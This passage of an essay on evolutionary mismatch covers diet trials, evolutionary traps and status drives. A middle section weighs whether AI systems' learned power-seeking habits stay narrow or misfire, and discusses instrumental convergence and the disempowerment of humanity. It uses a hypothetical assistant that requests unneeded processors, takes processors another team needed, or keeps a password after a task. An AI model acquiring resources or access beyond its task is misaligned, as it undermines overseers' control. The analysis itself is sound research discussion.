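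Three later trials also gave people food and compared their weight on two diets. Hamano and colleagues (2024) studied men in a Japanese hospital. Preston and colleagues (2025) supplied food to men living at home, and in *Ultraprocessed or minimally processed diets following healthy dietary guidelines*, Dicken and colleagues did the same for adults in England. As in Hall's trial, every participant was meant to try both diets.

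| Trial | Participants | Time on each diet | Energy intake | Body weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 20 adults | 2 weeks | 508 kcal a day higher on ultra-processed diet | Gain on ultra-processed diet, loss on the other |
| Hamano | 9 men | 1 week | 814 kcal a day higher on ultra-processed diet | 1.1 kg more gain on ultra-processed diet |
| Preston | 43 men | 3 weeks | No significant difference | No change on ultra-processed diet, loss on the other |
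| Dicken | 55 adults | 8 weeks | Lower on minimally processed diet | 1.05% loss on ultra-processed diet, 2.06% loss on the other |

In all four trials, people gained more weight or lost less on the ultra-processed diet than on the comparison diet. Rutigliani and colleagues call this evidence inconsistent because people on the ultra-processed diets variously gained, maintained and lost weight, but trials of this kind measure the difference between two diets. The critics' point about the size of the dietary change is stronger. Participants in Dicken's trial already got about 67 percent of their energy from ultra-processed food. One diet raised this to 91 percent and the other cut it to 2 percent, so the minimally processed diet was a much bigger change from what they usually ate. People also found it less appealing, ten dropped out while they were on it, and the difference in weight appeared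 only in the first of the two eight-week periods.

Some modern diets lead people to eat more than other diets do, at least for a few weeks. The trials do not show that sweetness is the reason, and they are too short to show that the extra eating causes obesity.

### Body fat in rich and poor populations

Comparisons between populations reflect much longer periods, though they are weaker evidence about causes. They can help assess an obvious rival explanation of obesity, that people in rich countries sit all day and burn less energy than foragers and farmers. If this were the main cause, the mismatch would have more to do with exercise than with food.

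*Energy expenditure and obesity across the economic spectrum* (McGrosky, Luke and colleagues, 2025) tested the idea with data on 4,213 adults from 34 populations. The data came from the doubly labeled water method, in which people drink water containing rare forms of hydrogen and oxygen. From the speed at which these leave the body, researchers calculate how much carbon dioxide a person produces and so how much energy they use. *Hunter-Gatherer Energetics and Human Obesity* (Pontzer, Raichlen and colleagues, 2012) had already used the method to test whether the Hadza burn more energy than Westerners.

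People in richer countries used more energy per day because they had bigger bodies. For a given body size, they used about 6 percent less, but the energy they used for physical activity was not significantly lower. The Hadza were level with Americans and Norwegians. McGrosky and colleagues calculated that differences in energy use could explain at most about a tenth of the extra body fat in richer populations.

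That leaves food as the main suspected cause. The evidence is partly indirect, because the researchers did not measure how much people ate but inferred it from energy use, since people whose weight is stable must eat about as much energy as they burn. Bigger bodies need more food, so higher intake may be partly a result of size. In the 25 populations with data on diet, people had more body fat where ultra-processed food made up a larger share of what they ate, even after adjusting for age, sex, energy use and economic development. Meat consumption showed no such relationship. But all the data were snapshots, and McGrosky and colleagues do not claim to have shown causation.

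Changes over time fit less well with the idea that sweet, processed food explains the rise in obesity. Rutigliani and colleagues note that obesity in the United States rose from about 12 percent to almost 35 percent between 1980 and 2016, while the share of ultra-processed food in the diet hardly changed. Americans have also cut back on added sugar since about 2000, and obesity has kept rising. A constant share is compatible with people eating more of everything, and weight gain may lag behind changes in diet by many years, but the timing still needs an explanation.

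Researchers disagree on what counts as highly processed food. Rutigliani and colleagues cite a study that used four definitions to rank 7,447 Spaniards by how much of this food they ate. No two definitions put more than half of the people in the same fifth of the ranking, and intake was linked to body mass index under only one.

Obesity contributes to more than 4 million deaths a year worldwide, but it is less clear how much of the harm would disappear with a change of diet. According to *Ultra-processed food exposure and health outcomes*, the minimally processed diet in Dicken's trial did more to lower triglycerides, a type of blood fat, but less to lower LDL cholesterol, which raises the risk of heart disease. Plentiful food has also done a lot of good. People in the richer populations were taller and had more muscle and other lean tissue, which accounted for most of their higher body mass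 index.

The harm also tends to come late in life, when most people have already had their children. If sugar is a mismatch, it therefore mainly reduces welfare rather than fitness. Lloyd and her co-authors accept such cases as mismatches and add that selection is slow to remove this kind of harm.

### Animals in evolutionary traps

For some animals the harm is immediate. Sea turtles hatch on beaches and find the sea by crawling toward the light it reflects. Where there are houses behind the beach, the hatchlings often crawl toward the electric lights instead and die. Many aquatic insects find water by the polarized light (light whose waves vibrate mostly in one direction) that its surface reflects. Solar panels also polarize light, and the insects lay their eggs on them. In 1983 the entomologists Darryl Gwynne and David Rentz described male Australian jewel beetles trying to mate with discarded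 beer bottles. The glass was brown and shiny like a female beetle, and had small bumps that reflected light much as her wing cases do.

Biologists call these cases evolutionary traps. A trap is more than a bad outcome in a new environment, and showing that one exists takes three pieces of evidence:

1. The animals prefer the bad option, or at least like it as much as a better one. It is not enough to find them there, since stronger rivals may have driven them out of the better places.
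2. Researchers have measured survival or reproduction, or something that stands in for them, under both options.
3. The animals that take the preferred option do worse than those that take the available alternative.

The solar panels meet this standard. Gábor Horváth and colleagues gave several species a choice of surfaces and found that they preferred the panels to water, and eggs laid on a panel cannot develop. The case for the beetles is weaker, because Gwynne and Rentz saw only a few males on bottles and nobody knows how many offspring the population lost as a result. Many people prefer sweet food to healthier food that is also available to them, but there is no good evidence that they have fewer children because of it, so sugar is not a trap in the strict sense.

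The insects preferred the panels to real water because the panels were a *supernormal stimulus*, a cue that is stronger than any in the native environment and draws a stronger response than the real thing. The biologist Niko Tinbergen studied many examples. Herring gull chicks peck at a red spot on the parent's bill to get food, but they pecked more at a thin red rod with white bands than at a realistic model of a gull's head.

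Suppose the insect's rule is "go to the surface in sight that polarizes light most". Suppose also that natural surfaces score from 0 to 70 on some scale of polarization, and that everything above 40 is water. An insect with this rule finds water whenever there is any in sight. An insect with the more careful rule "go to the surface that polarizes light most, but ignore anything above 70" would do equally well, because no natural surface scores above 70. Selection therefore doesn't favor the careful rule. If people then install a panel that scores 90, an insect with the simple rule will choose it over any pond.

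Cola is well within the range of sweetness that foragers knew from honey, which makes it hard to accept some writers' description of sugar as a supernormal stimulus. If modern food is supernormal, it is more likely to be in its combinations of nutrients. In Hall's trial, the ultra-processed meals got their energy from a more even mix of carbohydrate and fat than the meals people put together from unprocessed food. Few wild foods are rich in both. Food companies can adjust such mixtures until they sell well, so people have made this part of their environment themselves.

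### How to test a story about the past

In 1979 the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin accused their colleagues of explaining traits with plausible stories that nobody had tested. Critics call these just-so stories, after Rudyard Kipling's tales of how animals got their features. Mismatch explanations are open to the same criticism because "the ancestral diet" could mean the mostly vegetarian diet of early primates, the diet of later ancestors who ate more meat and cooked their food, the regional diets of the past 50,000 years, or the diets of the first farmers. Someone who wants to blame a modern food for a disease can pick whichever of these diets lacked it. Such stories are just as easy to tell about the desire for status or money.

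Lloyd, Sober and Wilson reply that "just-so story" is only another name for an untested hypothesis, and that every hypothesis starts out untested. This is true, but it does not fully answer the complaint, because someone can also redescribe E1 or T after a hypothesis fails a test. The best protection is to specify the parts of the hypothesis before testing it. The ProSocial World paper lists what a complete case needs: the population, the trait and how people or animals inherit it, its effects in E1 and E2, and the mechanism that produces those effects. The case gets stronger as evidence supports more of these.

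A mismatch hypothesis should also predict something that its rivals do not. Near the end of the Second World War, the German occupiers imposed a seven-month famine on the Dutch. People who were in the womb at the time later had more diet-related disease than people born earlier or later. Hunger may simply have damaged them. The mismatch explanation is that a fetus uses its own food supply as a cue to how much food there will be in later life and adjusts its metabolism accordingly, so these children were prepared for scarcity but grew up with plenty. If that is right, they would have suffered less had food stayed scarce, whereas if hunger simply damaged them, they should have been less healthy than others on any later diet.

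Researchers also need to know how often the trait went wrong in E1. Some aquatic insects try to lay their eggs in ponds without fish, but they sometimes choose ponds with fish, which eat their young. Both kinds of pond have always existed, so these mistakes are not evidence that the environment has changed.

The most convincing test is to alter the suspected cue and see whether the behavior changes. Horváth's group put white borders that do not polarize light on solar panels, which made the panels 10 to 26 times less attractive to the insects and solved the problem. This result does not depend on any account of the insects' evolutionary past.

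Uncertainty about the past does little harm to the sugar story, because under any plausible version of E1, sweetness was a sign of energy and sugar took work to get. It does more harm to bolder claims, such as the claim that people evolved to eat little carbohydrate. McGrosky and colleagues point out that foragers often eat more carbohydrate and less fat than the average American. The sugar story is weakest in what it claims about the present. Researchers cannot create people who dislike sugar, but they can compare diets that differ in sweetness and are alike in texture, bulk and price. Hall's two diets differed in several of these ways, so we cannot tell from his trial how much of the extra eating was due to a taste for sweetness.

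## Staying narrow and misfiring: two arguments, premise by premise

People who like sweet things are good at finding them, whether or not the sweet things do them any good. So a prediction that a habit "will not work" in a new setting may mean that the habit will have no effect there, or that it will still lead the agent to its usual target but without the usual benefit. For a habit of gathering resources, these predictions are very different, because in the second case the agent still acquires the resources.

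### Four outcomes in a new environment

Outside the environment where it was learned, a heuristic may do nothing because the cue that triggers it is missing. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes image classifiers, programs that label pictures, that came to rely on grass as a sign of a cow because most cows in the training photographs stood on grass. When a cow stood on a beach, the classifiers failed to recognize it without the grass.

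Even when the cue is present, the action may fail outright. An image classifier may label a picture of an empty green hillside as a herd of grazing sheep. Geirhos and colleagues call rules based on such cues shortcuts. Shortcuts do well on standard tests, whose pictures resemble the training pictures, but not in more demanding conditions.

A heuristic may also reach its immediate target but miss the payoff, as when someone who craves sweetness drinks a diet cola. We have to specify the payoff before we can classify an outcome. Overeating ordinary sugar, for example, also counts as a miss if we take the payoff of the taste for sweetness to be good health, but not if we take it to be energy.

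Finally, the heuristic may still work in the new setting. Ngo and colleagues point out that InstructGPT, a language model OpenAI trained to follow instructions in English, also followed instructions in French.

| Outcome | Does the cue trigger the action? | Immediate target | Payoff | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inactivity | No | Not pursued | None | Cow on a beach |
| Outright failure | Yes | Missed | None | Empty hillside labeled as sheep |
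| Target without payoff | Yes | Reached | None | Diet cola |
| Continued payoff | Yes | Reached | Obtained | Instructions in French |

All four can happen to a power-seeking heuristic. The office assistant described earlier learned in training to request extra computing time whenever some is available. Suppose a company now connects it to an account with a large computing provider. If the account shows no spare capacity, the assistant requests nothing. If it shows spare capacity but the assistant uses an outdated command, it gets an error message. If the command works but the task is to write a short email, the assistant ends up with a hundred idle processors. If the command works and the task is a large simulation, the processors help, as extra computing time did in training.

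The error message and the idle processors are both examples of misfiring, because the cue triggers the request but the payoff does not follow. Of the two, only the idle processors give the assistant power.

AI researchers similarly distinguish two ways a well-behaved system can go wrong outside its training distribution. Ngo and colleagues define *capability misgeneralization* as acting incompetently, and *goal misgeneralization* as competently advancing a high-level goal that the developers did not intend. The error message is an example of capability misgeneralization. The idle processors are an example of goal misgeneralization if we can describe the assistant as pursuing computing time. Inactivity counts as capability misgeneralization when the situation called for action, as it did with the cow on the beach.

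Continued payoff is neither kind of failure, but developers won't always want it. Suppose the assistant runs its simulation on processors that another team needed. If the automatic scorer checks only the simulation's quality, the assistant gets its payoff by taking processors that its developers would not have wanted it to take.

Making a system more capable can turn one kind of failure into the other. Ngo and colleagues illustrate this with a system that plans using a learned model of what its actions will lead to and a learned measure of how good those results are. Better predictions would usually reduce capability misgeneralization, but if the measure is wrong, they also help the system plan more effectively toward the wrong goal. For example, an assistant that learns to correct its outdated command no longer gets error messages, but it may now obtain processors that sit idle.

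### Being triggered and being successful

A heuristic has narrow activation if only situations like its native environment trigger it. It has narrow success if it achieves its payoff only in such situations, even if others also trigger it. Hatchling turtles' habit of crawling toward light has wide activation but narrow success, because lit houses also trigger it and lead them away from the sea.

How often the habit triggers a request and how often the request helps can vary independently. Suppose the assistant meets 100 new tasks, spare computing time is visible in 60 of them, and extra time would improve the result in 15 of those 60. The assistant makes 60 requests, of which 45 are misfires. Now suppose the tasks become so easy that extra time never helps. The assistant still makes 60 requests, and all of them are misfires. To reduce that number, the company would have to hide the spare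 capacity or train the assistant to respond to a more specific cue.

### The argument for staying narrow

The case for expecting learned power-seeking to stay narrow has three premises:

1. Agents with limited computation act mostly on learned heuristics.
2. A learned heuristic works only where the environment has the structure it relies on.
3. Situations that offer large-scale power lack the structure that power-seeking heuristics rely on.

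The conclusion is that power-seeking heuristics will be inactive or ineffective in those situations.

The first premise is empirical, and much of the evidence for it comes from people. Fabi and Hagendorff (2022), in *Why we need biased AI*, list three limits on human thought: people have little time and so little data, have little computing power, and cannot copy information directly from one brain to another. AI systems do not share these limits, at least in theory. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, learned from text that would take a person 5,000 years to speak aloud. But real systems still have finite resources. Fabi and Hagendorff also argue that heuristics could make machines more accurate in uncertain environments, so machines might benefit from them even with unlimited computing power.

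The word "mostly" is also a problem. An agent that acts out of habit 999 times in 1,000 and plans once might plan just when an unusual opportunity for power comes up. People often stop and think when the stakes are high, and an AI system might do the same. The conclusion follows only if agents rely on heuristics in situations that offer large-scale power, and their everyday behavior may be a poor guide to whether they do.

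Research on simple rules and on mismatch strongly supports the second premise. The premise is empirical, but it can easily become true by definition if we count whatever a rule turns out to need as "structure". However, the supporting research is about when heuristics succeed, and it gives no reason to expect them to be inactive where they fail. Churchill's habit, for example, was fully active on Fifth Avenue. To conclude that power-seeking heuristics will be inactive, we need narrow activation as an additional premise.

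Whether learned rules activate narrowly is an empirical question, and existing cases give evidence both ways. Ngo and colleagues suggest that training may favor rules with fewer conditions because they are simpler to represent. "Follow instructions" is simpler than "follow instructions in English", which may be why InstructGPT also obeyed in French. Some image classifiers have confidently labeled an enormous range of pictures "guitar", including abstract patterns and what looks to people like random noise. On the other hand, a system that detected pneumonia in X-rays had partly learned to recognize which hospital had taken the scan, for instance from a metal token in the image, and to use how common pneumonia was there. Because part of what it had learned was specific to particular hospitals, it did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones.

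"Ineffective" is also ambiguous. The assistant with a hundred idle processors was ineffective at improving its email but entirely effective at getting processors. The second premise concerns the benefit of power-seeking habits, so it supports only the conclusion that they will stop serving the purpose for which training rewarded them. To show that they will stop producing power, one would also have to show that the skills involved fail.

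One reason to accept the third premise is that training cannot easily include real opportunities for large-scale power. Carlsmith observes that if a system has more influence over the world after release than it had in training, this difference is itself a distribution shift. For example, a system that has only handled practice accounts has no experience of running a company's finances.

One objection to the third premise is that the relevant structure may be very general. If a power-seeking habit relies only on the fact that more resources leave more ways to succeed, that structure may be present almost everywhere. A second objection is that an opportunity for great power may look ordinary. Carlsmith notes that most people will never try to found a billion-dollar company, but would cross the street to pick up a check for a billion dollars. Crossing a street is familiar and requires no new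 skill, however large the check. Power can also build up through many small steps that each resemble something in training, such as keeping a password after a task is over. The third premise is therefore an empirical claim about how power becomes available, and whether it is true may depend on the kind of system.

### The argument for misfiring

The rival argument has four premises:

1. Cues set off learned heuristics.
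2. Cues can outlast payoffs.
3. Competence can outlast payoffs too.
4. Designers cannot list the cues in advance.

The conclusion is that power-seeking heuristics will become active in new settings and competently gather power there, with results that nobody planned.

The first premise is true by definition, since a learned heuristic is a rule that maps cues to actions. How often a cue produces the action in a system that has other habits, and may also be able to reason, is an empirical question. Carlsmith suggests that training could give systems habits of thought that steer them away from plans involving unwanted power-seeking, because developers will penalize any such behavior they observe. A system that notices spare capacity might then be more inclined to hold back than to request it. He doubts that this would be easy to achieve in a system that plans and could see what it would gain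 from power. And if restraint is also a learned heuristic, it too can fail outside its native environment. Anyone who relies on restraint to prevent misfires therefore needs a reason to expect it to transfer to new settings better than the habit it holds back.

Thorstad has a different reason for doubting that cues will control capable systems. He asked GPT-4o, a language model OpenAI released in 2024, whether it would collect keys and leave the chests closed in a game that rewards opening chests. The model rejected the strategy and correctly explained why it would lose. This shows the model could recognize a misfire when someone described one, but it is much weaker evidence about what the model would do in the middle of a long task, when nobody had raised the question. Carlsmith makes the general point that a system can understand what its developers want without pursuing it.

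The second premise is only that cues *can* outlast payoffs, so a single example is enough to establish it. In a computer simulation by David Ackley and Michael Littman, agents evolved in a world where trees hid them from predators. Carlsmith, who relies on another writer's account of the experiment, reports that the agents became so attached to trees that after reproductive age they starved rather than leave them. Staying near a tree no longer helped an old agent, but selection could not correct a mistake made after the agent had finished reproducing.

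How often this happens in broadly trained systems is an empirical question. Thorstad expects such errors to become rarer with broader training. Ngo and colleagues agree that training on more tasks would remove many misleading associations, but expect some to survive, and habits of acquiring resources are likely candidates. Geirhos and colleagues found that larger data sets did not eliminate shortcuts in image recognition, because even very large image collections contained systematic biases. Their evidence comes from classifiers that were state of the art around 2020, so it doesn't show how far the same holds for today's much broader systems.

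Defenders of the misfiring argument can support the third premise by pointing to agents that kept skillfully collecting keys they could not use. Critics can object that these skills were very simple. The skills that gain a system a few more processors may be of little use for gaining control of an institution, where people would notice and resist. In reply, Ngo and colleagues cite networks that learned to solve algorithmic problems and then often handled longer versions than any in their training. This evidence does not fully answer the objection, because people do not try to stop a network from solving a long problem. Researchers have to measure separately for each skill how far competence carries over.

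The fourth premise concerns what designers can know. Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were larger and always at the top right or bottom left, while the moons were always at the top left or bottom right. A network could therefore get every picture right by using shape, size or location. This network used location, but no test with similar pictures could have revealed that.

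Animals can also rely on cues that no one would have thought to consider. In one experiment, rats seemed to find their way through a maze by subtle differences in color, which they see poorly, but they turned out to be smelling the paint.

But a misfire can be *unforeseen*, meaning that nobody predicted it, without being *unpredictable*, meaning that nobody could have predicted it from the information available. The researchers revealed the network's rule by moving the stars and moons to new positions, after which it did no better than random guessing. They could do this without a complete list of cues, because they only had to think of location as a possibility and test it. Similarly, someone who knew that aquatic insects find water by polarized light could have predicted the trouble with solar panels before anyone installed one. The fourth premise shows that some misfires will probably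 be unforeseen. Whether they are unpredictable depends on how many possible cues there are and how easily developers can test them.

People can also predict an overall result without predicting the details. Carlsmith mentions the Go-playing program AlphaGo. Its designers did not foresee its every move, but they intended it to play well, and once it was beating champions an onlooker could reasonably expect it to win. An auditor might similarly be able to say that a system tends to accumulate computing time without knowing which tasks will prompt it to do so. Carlsmith adds that behavior can be foreseen but unintended, as when designers release a system they think quite likely to seek power in ways they do not want. The conclusion that "nobody planned" the results would still be true in that case.

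### Where the published positions fit

The AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner developed *shard theory*, the best-known account of values as learned responses to context. *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), where Turner was then a researcher, describes shards as influences on decisions that past rewards have formed and that become active in certain contexts. When a person sees a friend smile, for example, the brain registers a reward and strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as the decision to spend time with the friend or to tell a joke. Those thoughts then become more likely in similar situations.

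On this view, an agent need not pursue the payoff its developers trained it for. Pope gave the example of GPT-4 on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research. Developers trained the language model to predict text as accurately as possible, but in his view, accurate prediction is not a goal the model itself has.

Shard theory doesn't necessarily support the narrowness argument. A shard influences behavior only in its own context, but that context can be very wide. If a shard for acquiring resources activates whenever resources are within reach, it will be active in most situations that offer power. This is consistent with CHAI's summary of the theory, in which a reward both strengthens and generalizes the thoughts that led to it. Critics have complained that the theory doesn't define a shard precisely, and without a precise definition it is hard to predict how wide a shard's context will be.

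Victoria Krakovna, an AI safety researcher who has worked on theorems about power-seeking, made a different reply in a discussion with Turner. She suggested that power would also be useful for most goals that depend on context, though she called this a vague intuition that she could not yet make precise. For instance, a person may want to please a friend only when they are together, but money would still help at those times. Her reply assumes some planning. A person who wants the friend to be happy may see how money could help, but a bare rule such as "tell a joke when your friend looks sad" would not lead anyone to look for money. Krakovna's point therefore applies most directly to systems that get their aims from learned habits and plan how to achieve them.

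Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, has proposed a *behavioral selection model*, which predicts a system's motives by identifying which patterns inside the system would cause behavior that leads training to keep those patterns. A habit of gathering resources meets this criterion if it helped to earn reward. So does a desire for reward itself, or a long-term aim for which the system needs power, if it produced equally successful behavior in training. These motives may lead to very different behavior in situations that training did not cover. The model can explain why a power-seeking habit might survive training, but it does not determine how widely the habit will be active afterwards.

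Carlsmith mainly discusses systems that plan, but he also sketches a way to reach a similar conclusion from past usefulness alone. Suppose a system has behaved in ways that bring about a certain kind of outcome in many complex circumstances. If we should expect this behavior to carry over to a new circumstance, and gaining power would promote the outcome there, then we should expect the system to seek power. He acknowledges that much depends on the assumption that the behavior carries over, which is where the two sides disagree. He adds that the case is weaker if developers trained the system to produce the outcome without any power-seeking they could observe.

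Thorstad's criticism of instrumental convergence separates three claims that apply to habits as well as plans. *Goal realization* is the claim that certain things, such as resources, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations. *Goal pursuit* is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. *Catastrophic goal pursuit* is the claim that they would be likely to pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded. Thorstad objects that people infer pursuit from usefulness. The narrowness argument contains the reverse mistake if it infers that agents will not act on power-seeking habits in a new setting from the claim that those habits will be useless there, since a cue can set off an old habit even where it has become useless.

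The misfiring argument supports at most a version of goal pursuit, because none of its four premises concerns how much power a habit will gather. Thorstad thinks that an agent with goals would pursue power to a catastrophic degree only if it were misaligned in an extreme way, for example by giving far too little weight to the harm of disempowering people. An agent acting on habit need not weigh that harm at all, so a habit could do damage without such extreme goals. But a habit of only requesting spare processors would not lead to control over a government unless it grew, perhaps because the system started to plan around it or because thousands of copies shared it.

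Whether habits grow like this is also an empirical question, and Ngo and colleagues give a human example of one that did. People evolved to seek the approval of those around them and grow up seeking it, but many now seek it from huge numbers of strangers, through social media and other means that did not exist when the desire evolved.

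## Status and acquisition drives in modern settings

The desire for approval could extend from a village to the whole world because it isn't tied to particular people or ways of earning approval. The taste for sugar is more rigid, since babies are born with it. But people learn to want banknotes, a chess rating or a law degree from the society around them, and some then pursue these things for most of their lives.

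### An inherited drive with a learned target

*Men's status and reproductive success in 33 nonindustrial societies* (von Rueden and Jaeggi, 2016) defines social status as a person's relative access to contested resources within a group, particularly to the deference or admiration of its members. People gain status through dominance, the ability to harm others, or prestige, the ability to benefit them. Neither depends on one particular skill or possession. Foragers can earn prestige by hunting well, while hosts of potlatch ceremonies among Native Americans on the northwest coast earned it by giving away property. In nineteenth-century English novels, a gentleman's income in pounds often indicates his rank.

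We can think of such a drive as a heuristic that is partly inherited and partly learned. The inherited part is roughly "pursue whatever earns deference here", and people learn what earns deference by watching whom others admire or obey. A forager who moves to a city keeps the inherited part and has to learn only what city people respect. The cue that triggers the drive is deference itself, such as attention, praise or invitations, which looks much the same whether people are admiring a hunter or a surgeon.

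Money is the clearest evidence that people learn what to acquire. *Money as tool, money as drug* (Lea and Webley, 2006) points out that money has existed for only about 3,000 years, too short a time for much genetic adaptation to it. People from cultures that never used money also take it up quickly when they move to one that does, so whatever drive they inherited was not specifically for money.

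The behaviorist B. F. Skinner suggested how an object could acquire such power through learning. A token that an animal has always received with food becomes rewarding in itself, but mainly when the animal is hungry. Money is associated with food, warmth, entertainment and much else, so its appeal does not depend on any one need, such as hunger.

People in so many societies may seek status because they inherit the drive, or because they discover for themselves, in each society, that high standing is useful. To decide between these explanations, we need cases in which the old cue is present but high standing is not useful.

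### Money as a tool and money as a drug

Lea and Webley distinguish two ways something new can become a strong motivator. A *tool* motivates people because it gets them something they already want. On this account, people want money for what they can do with it. A *drug*, in their extended sense, stimulates an evolved system of motivation without delivering the benefit for which the system evolved, as artificial sweeteners such as saccharin do. If money is a drug, it is a "cognitive drug", because its effect depends on what people understand about it rather than on how it looks or tastes.

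Lea and Webley propose that money acts on two older motives. One is the motive to trade, which they think grew out of exchanging favors with people outside the family. Opportunities for exchange trigger this motive, and money can make such an opportunity seem present even when trading has no real advantage. The other is the pleasure of handling small objects, which is strong in children. They call this part of their theory speculative.

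Their evidence that money is more than a tool comes from situations in which its appeal doesn't match its usefulness. Suppose a woman earning $50,000 could have either no raise and stable prices, or a 5 percent raise and 6 percent inflation. The raise would bring her salary to $52,500, which would buy only what about $49,500 bought before. If she prefers the second option, she is responding to the number rather than to what it buys. Economists call this *money illusion*, and experiments and surveys have found it in consumers, investors and small firms.

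Gifts are another example. Webley and colleagues found that young British adults thought it inappropriate to give their mothers money, but considered a book token, which buys only books, much more acceptable. If money were merely a tool, it would be the better gift, because the mother could spend it on a book or anything else. In a brain-imaging experiment, immediate tokens for an online bookshop activated areas that researchers associate with immediate reward, although any book would have taken days to arrive.

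Other behavior fits the tool account well. When a currency collapses, people quickly lose interest in it and look for dollars. Many people also adopted bank cards readily, although a card feels nothing like a coin. Lea and Webley accept that money is a tool and argue only that this does not fully explain people's interest in it.

*Evolutionary psychology and functionally empty metaphors* (2006) objects that the distinction is too loose to reveal much about money, because it is unclear how it applies to sex, food and drugs. Food illustrates the problem. In a commentary printed with Lea and Webley's article, Giorgio Ascoli and Kevin McCabe cite brain scans of people who craved food after missing a meal or two, whose brain activity resembled that of addicts waiting for a drug. The hypothalamus, which monitors the body's energy supply, became more active only in people who had fasted for 36 hours.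 If ordinary appetite works like a craving for a drug, it is unclear what we learn by calling money a drug.

The psychiatrist George Ainslie agreed that money has an emotional value beyond its use, but saw no need to derive it from instincts for trading or play. He asked why either instinct should make coins look larger than they are, one of the effects Lea and Webley wanted to explain. In his view, people get emotional rewards from prizes that are hard enough to win, and money makes a good prize because everyone competes for it. He mentioned acquaintances who were tempted to drive farther for cheaper gasoline than the savings justified, just for the feeling of winning.

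The philosopher Joseph Agassi made the objection most relevant to power. He argued that money gives its owner a set of options, and that most people want the options rather than the money. He thought the desire for as many options as possible has deeper biological roots than money does. If he is right, money is a new means that really does satisfy an old drive for something close to power.

The critics are right that the two metaphors do not sort motives cleanly. Lea and Webley concede that either could stretch to cover all the evidence, and that their anomalies might have many separate explanations. Money illusion, for example, may arise partly because people find it hard to track prices and salaries at the same time. The examples still show that money keeps some of its pull when it has become less useful or has no use, but not how much of an ordinary working life depends on that pull.

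### Approval from strangers

On social media, the cue is a sign of other people's approval. In a small community, the people who approved of someone were often the same people who could help. Von Rueden and Jaeggi note that in various nonindustrial societies, high status means having many allies, who provide support in conflicts, illness and food shortages. A "like" from a stranger is a sign of approval, but it doesn't provide an ally. If one follower in 100,000 would bring food to a sick person, someone with a million followers would have ten helpers, which a well-liked villager might match.

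Ngo and colleagues describe the pursuit of huge audiences as an extrapolation of the wish for local approval, and add that some people even seek the approval of later generations. Someone who wants an online following has to learn what holds the attention of people they will never meet, and old ways of pleasing neighbors are of limited use.

Ngo and colleagues offer this as an illustration and do not report data on social media users. A large audience can bring income, customers or friends, so many people may want one for practical reasons. Fame after death is a better test, because nobody can receive help or money from admirers who will live two centuries later. Some people still care a great deal about how later generations will remember them. Their descendants might benefit from a famous name, but this seems unlikely to be the main attraction for someone with no children. These people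 appear to want approval even without any prospect of the usual rewards.

### Rank in games and professions

Rank is easier to separate from its practical benefits in games than in jobs. A good hunter in a foraging society shows a skill that feeds people, and von Rueden and Jaeggi report that the best hunters attract more allies and food-sharing partners. A chess player who climbs the ratings at a local club also outperforms rivals in front of people who care about the result, so the cue is much the same. The player may study openings for years to gain a few places, although a higher rating provides no food and usually no money.

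Ainslie would explain the player's effort by the rarity of the achievement, without appealing to an old drive for status. He observes that the rarer a sporting feat seems, the more it stirs people. But he also notes that gambling for money is more exciting than gambling for points, even when people gamble purely for fun. This suggests that people enjoy winning something more when others value it, as we would expect if culture supplies the target of a drive for status.

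Professional rank is harder to interpret because it usually comes with a salary. Questionnaires give some evidence that people value rank and money separately. In studies by Tang and colleagues, which Lea and Webley review, seeing money as a sign of achievement, respect and power was almost unrelated to budgeting carefully. A lawyer may therefore care a lot about earning more than her colleagues without caring much about what the extra money would buy.

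Lea and Webley prefer to say that the lawyer is using money as a tool for gaining status, and they do not count her case as evidence for the drug account. Their reading seems reasonable, but it leaves open whether the status brings her any of the benefits that made the drive useful to her ancestors.

### What status did for reproduction

The original benefit of a trait that natural selection shaped was reproductive success. Researchers cannot measure how many children high-status people had in the distant past, but they can study recent societies without modern contraception and medicine.

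Von Rueden and Jaeggi combined 288 statistical results from 46 studies of men in 33 nonindustrial societies. The studies measured status by physical strength or size, hunting skill, wealth or political influence, and reproductive success by, for example, the number of wives, births or surviving children. The average correlation was 0.19, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.31. Status therefore accounted for less than 4 percent of the variation in men's reproductive success, but a small advantage can influence evolution if it lasts for many generations.

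The correlation was much stronger in other primates, at 0.80 across 53 results. Those results covered only mating success, but in human societies that allowed men several wives, the correlation with mating success was still only about 0.20. Von Rueden and Jaeggi suggest several reasons for the gap, including that people depend on each other more for food and can form coalitions against anyone who becomes too dominant.

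They found that status mattered about as much among foragers as among farmers, although they had expected that it might matter less among foragers, who often limit inequality. The correlation was 0.18 for foragers, 0.17 for people who grew crops in small gardens and 0.18 for those who farmed with plows and animals. It was 0.29 for herders, but only 15 results came from herders, and the difference was not statistically significant.

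The type of status made no significant difference either. Hunters, rich men and political leaders all tended to have more reproductive success. This is important evidence for a drive with a learned target, because if several routes to status led to children, selection could favor people who worked out which route their own society rewarded. But status did not always bring more children. Among the Yanomamö of the Amazon, warriors had more surviving children than other men, but among the Waorani, who live in similar conditions, they did not. A man who pursued his society's idea of success could therefore still gain no reproductive advantage.

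The link between status and the number of surviving children was also about a third weaker in monogamous societies than in those that allowed men several wives. Smith notes in *Status effects on men's reproductive success* that this difference was clearer than any between ways of getting food. All these results are correlations, and a man's health, for example, could improve both his standing and his chances of having children. The results also cover only men. Women in many of these societies influence community decisions and disputes, but the analysis cannot show whether this affected how many children they had.

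### Income and children in industrial societies

As birth rates fell in industrializing countries, high-status families were among the first to have fewer children. For most of the twentieth century, higher-income people in most rich countries had fewer children than poorer people. Some evolutionary researchers took this as proof that people are badly adapted to industrial society. More recent studies find a different pattern, especially for men.

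Kolk (2022), in *The relationship between life-course accumulated income and childbearing*, used Swedish registers to add up people's incomes between the ages of 20 and 60. This avoids the common problem that a mother who works less while her children are small may look poor in a single year, even if her lifetime income is high. Among Swedish men born between 1940 and 1970, those with higher lifetime incomes had more children in every birth cohort. Among women, the poorest had the most children in the early cohorts and the fewest in the later ones.

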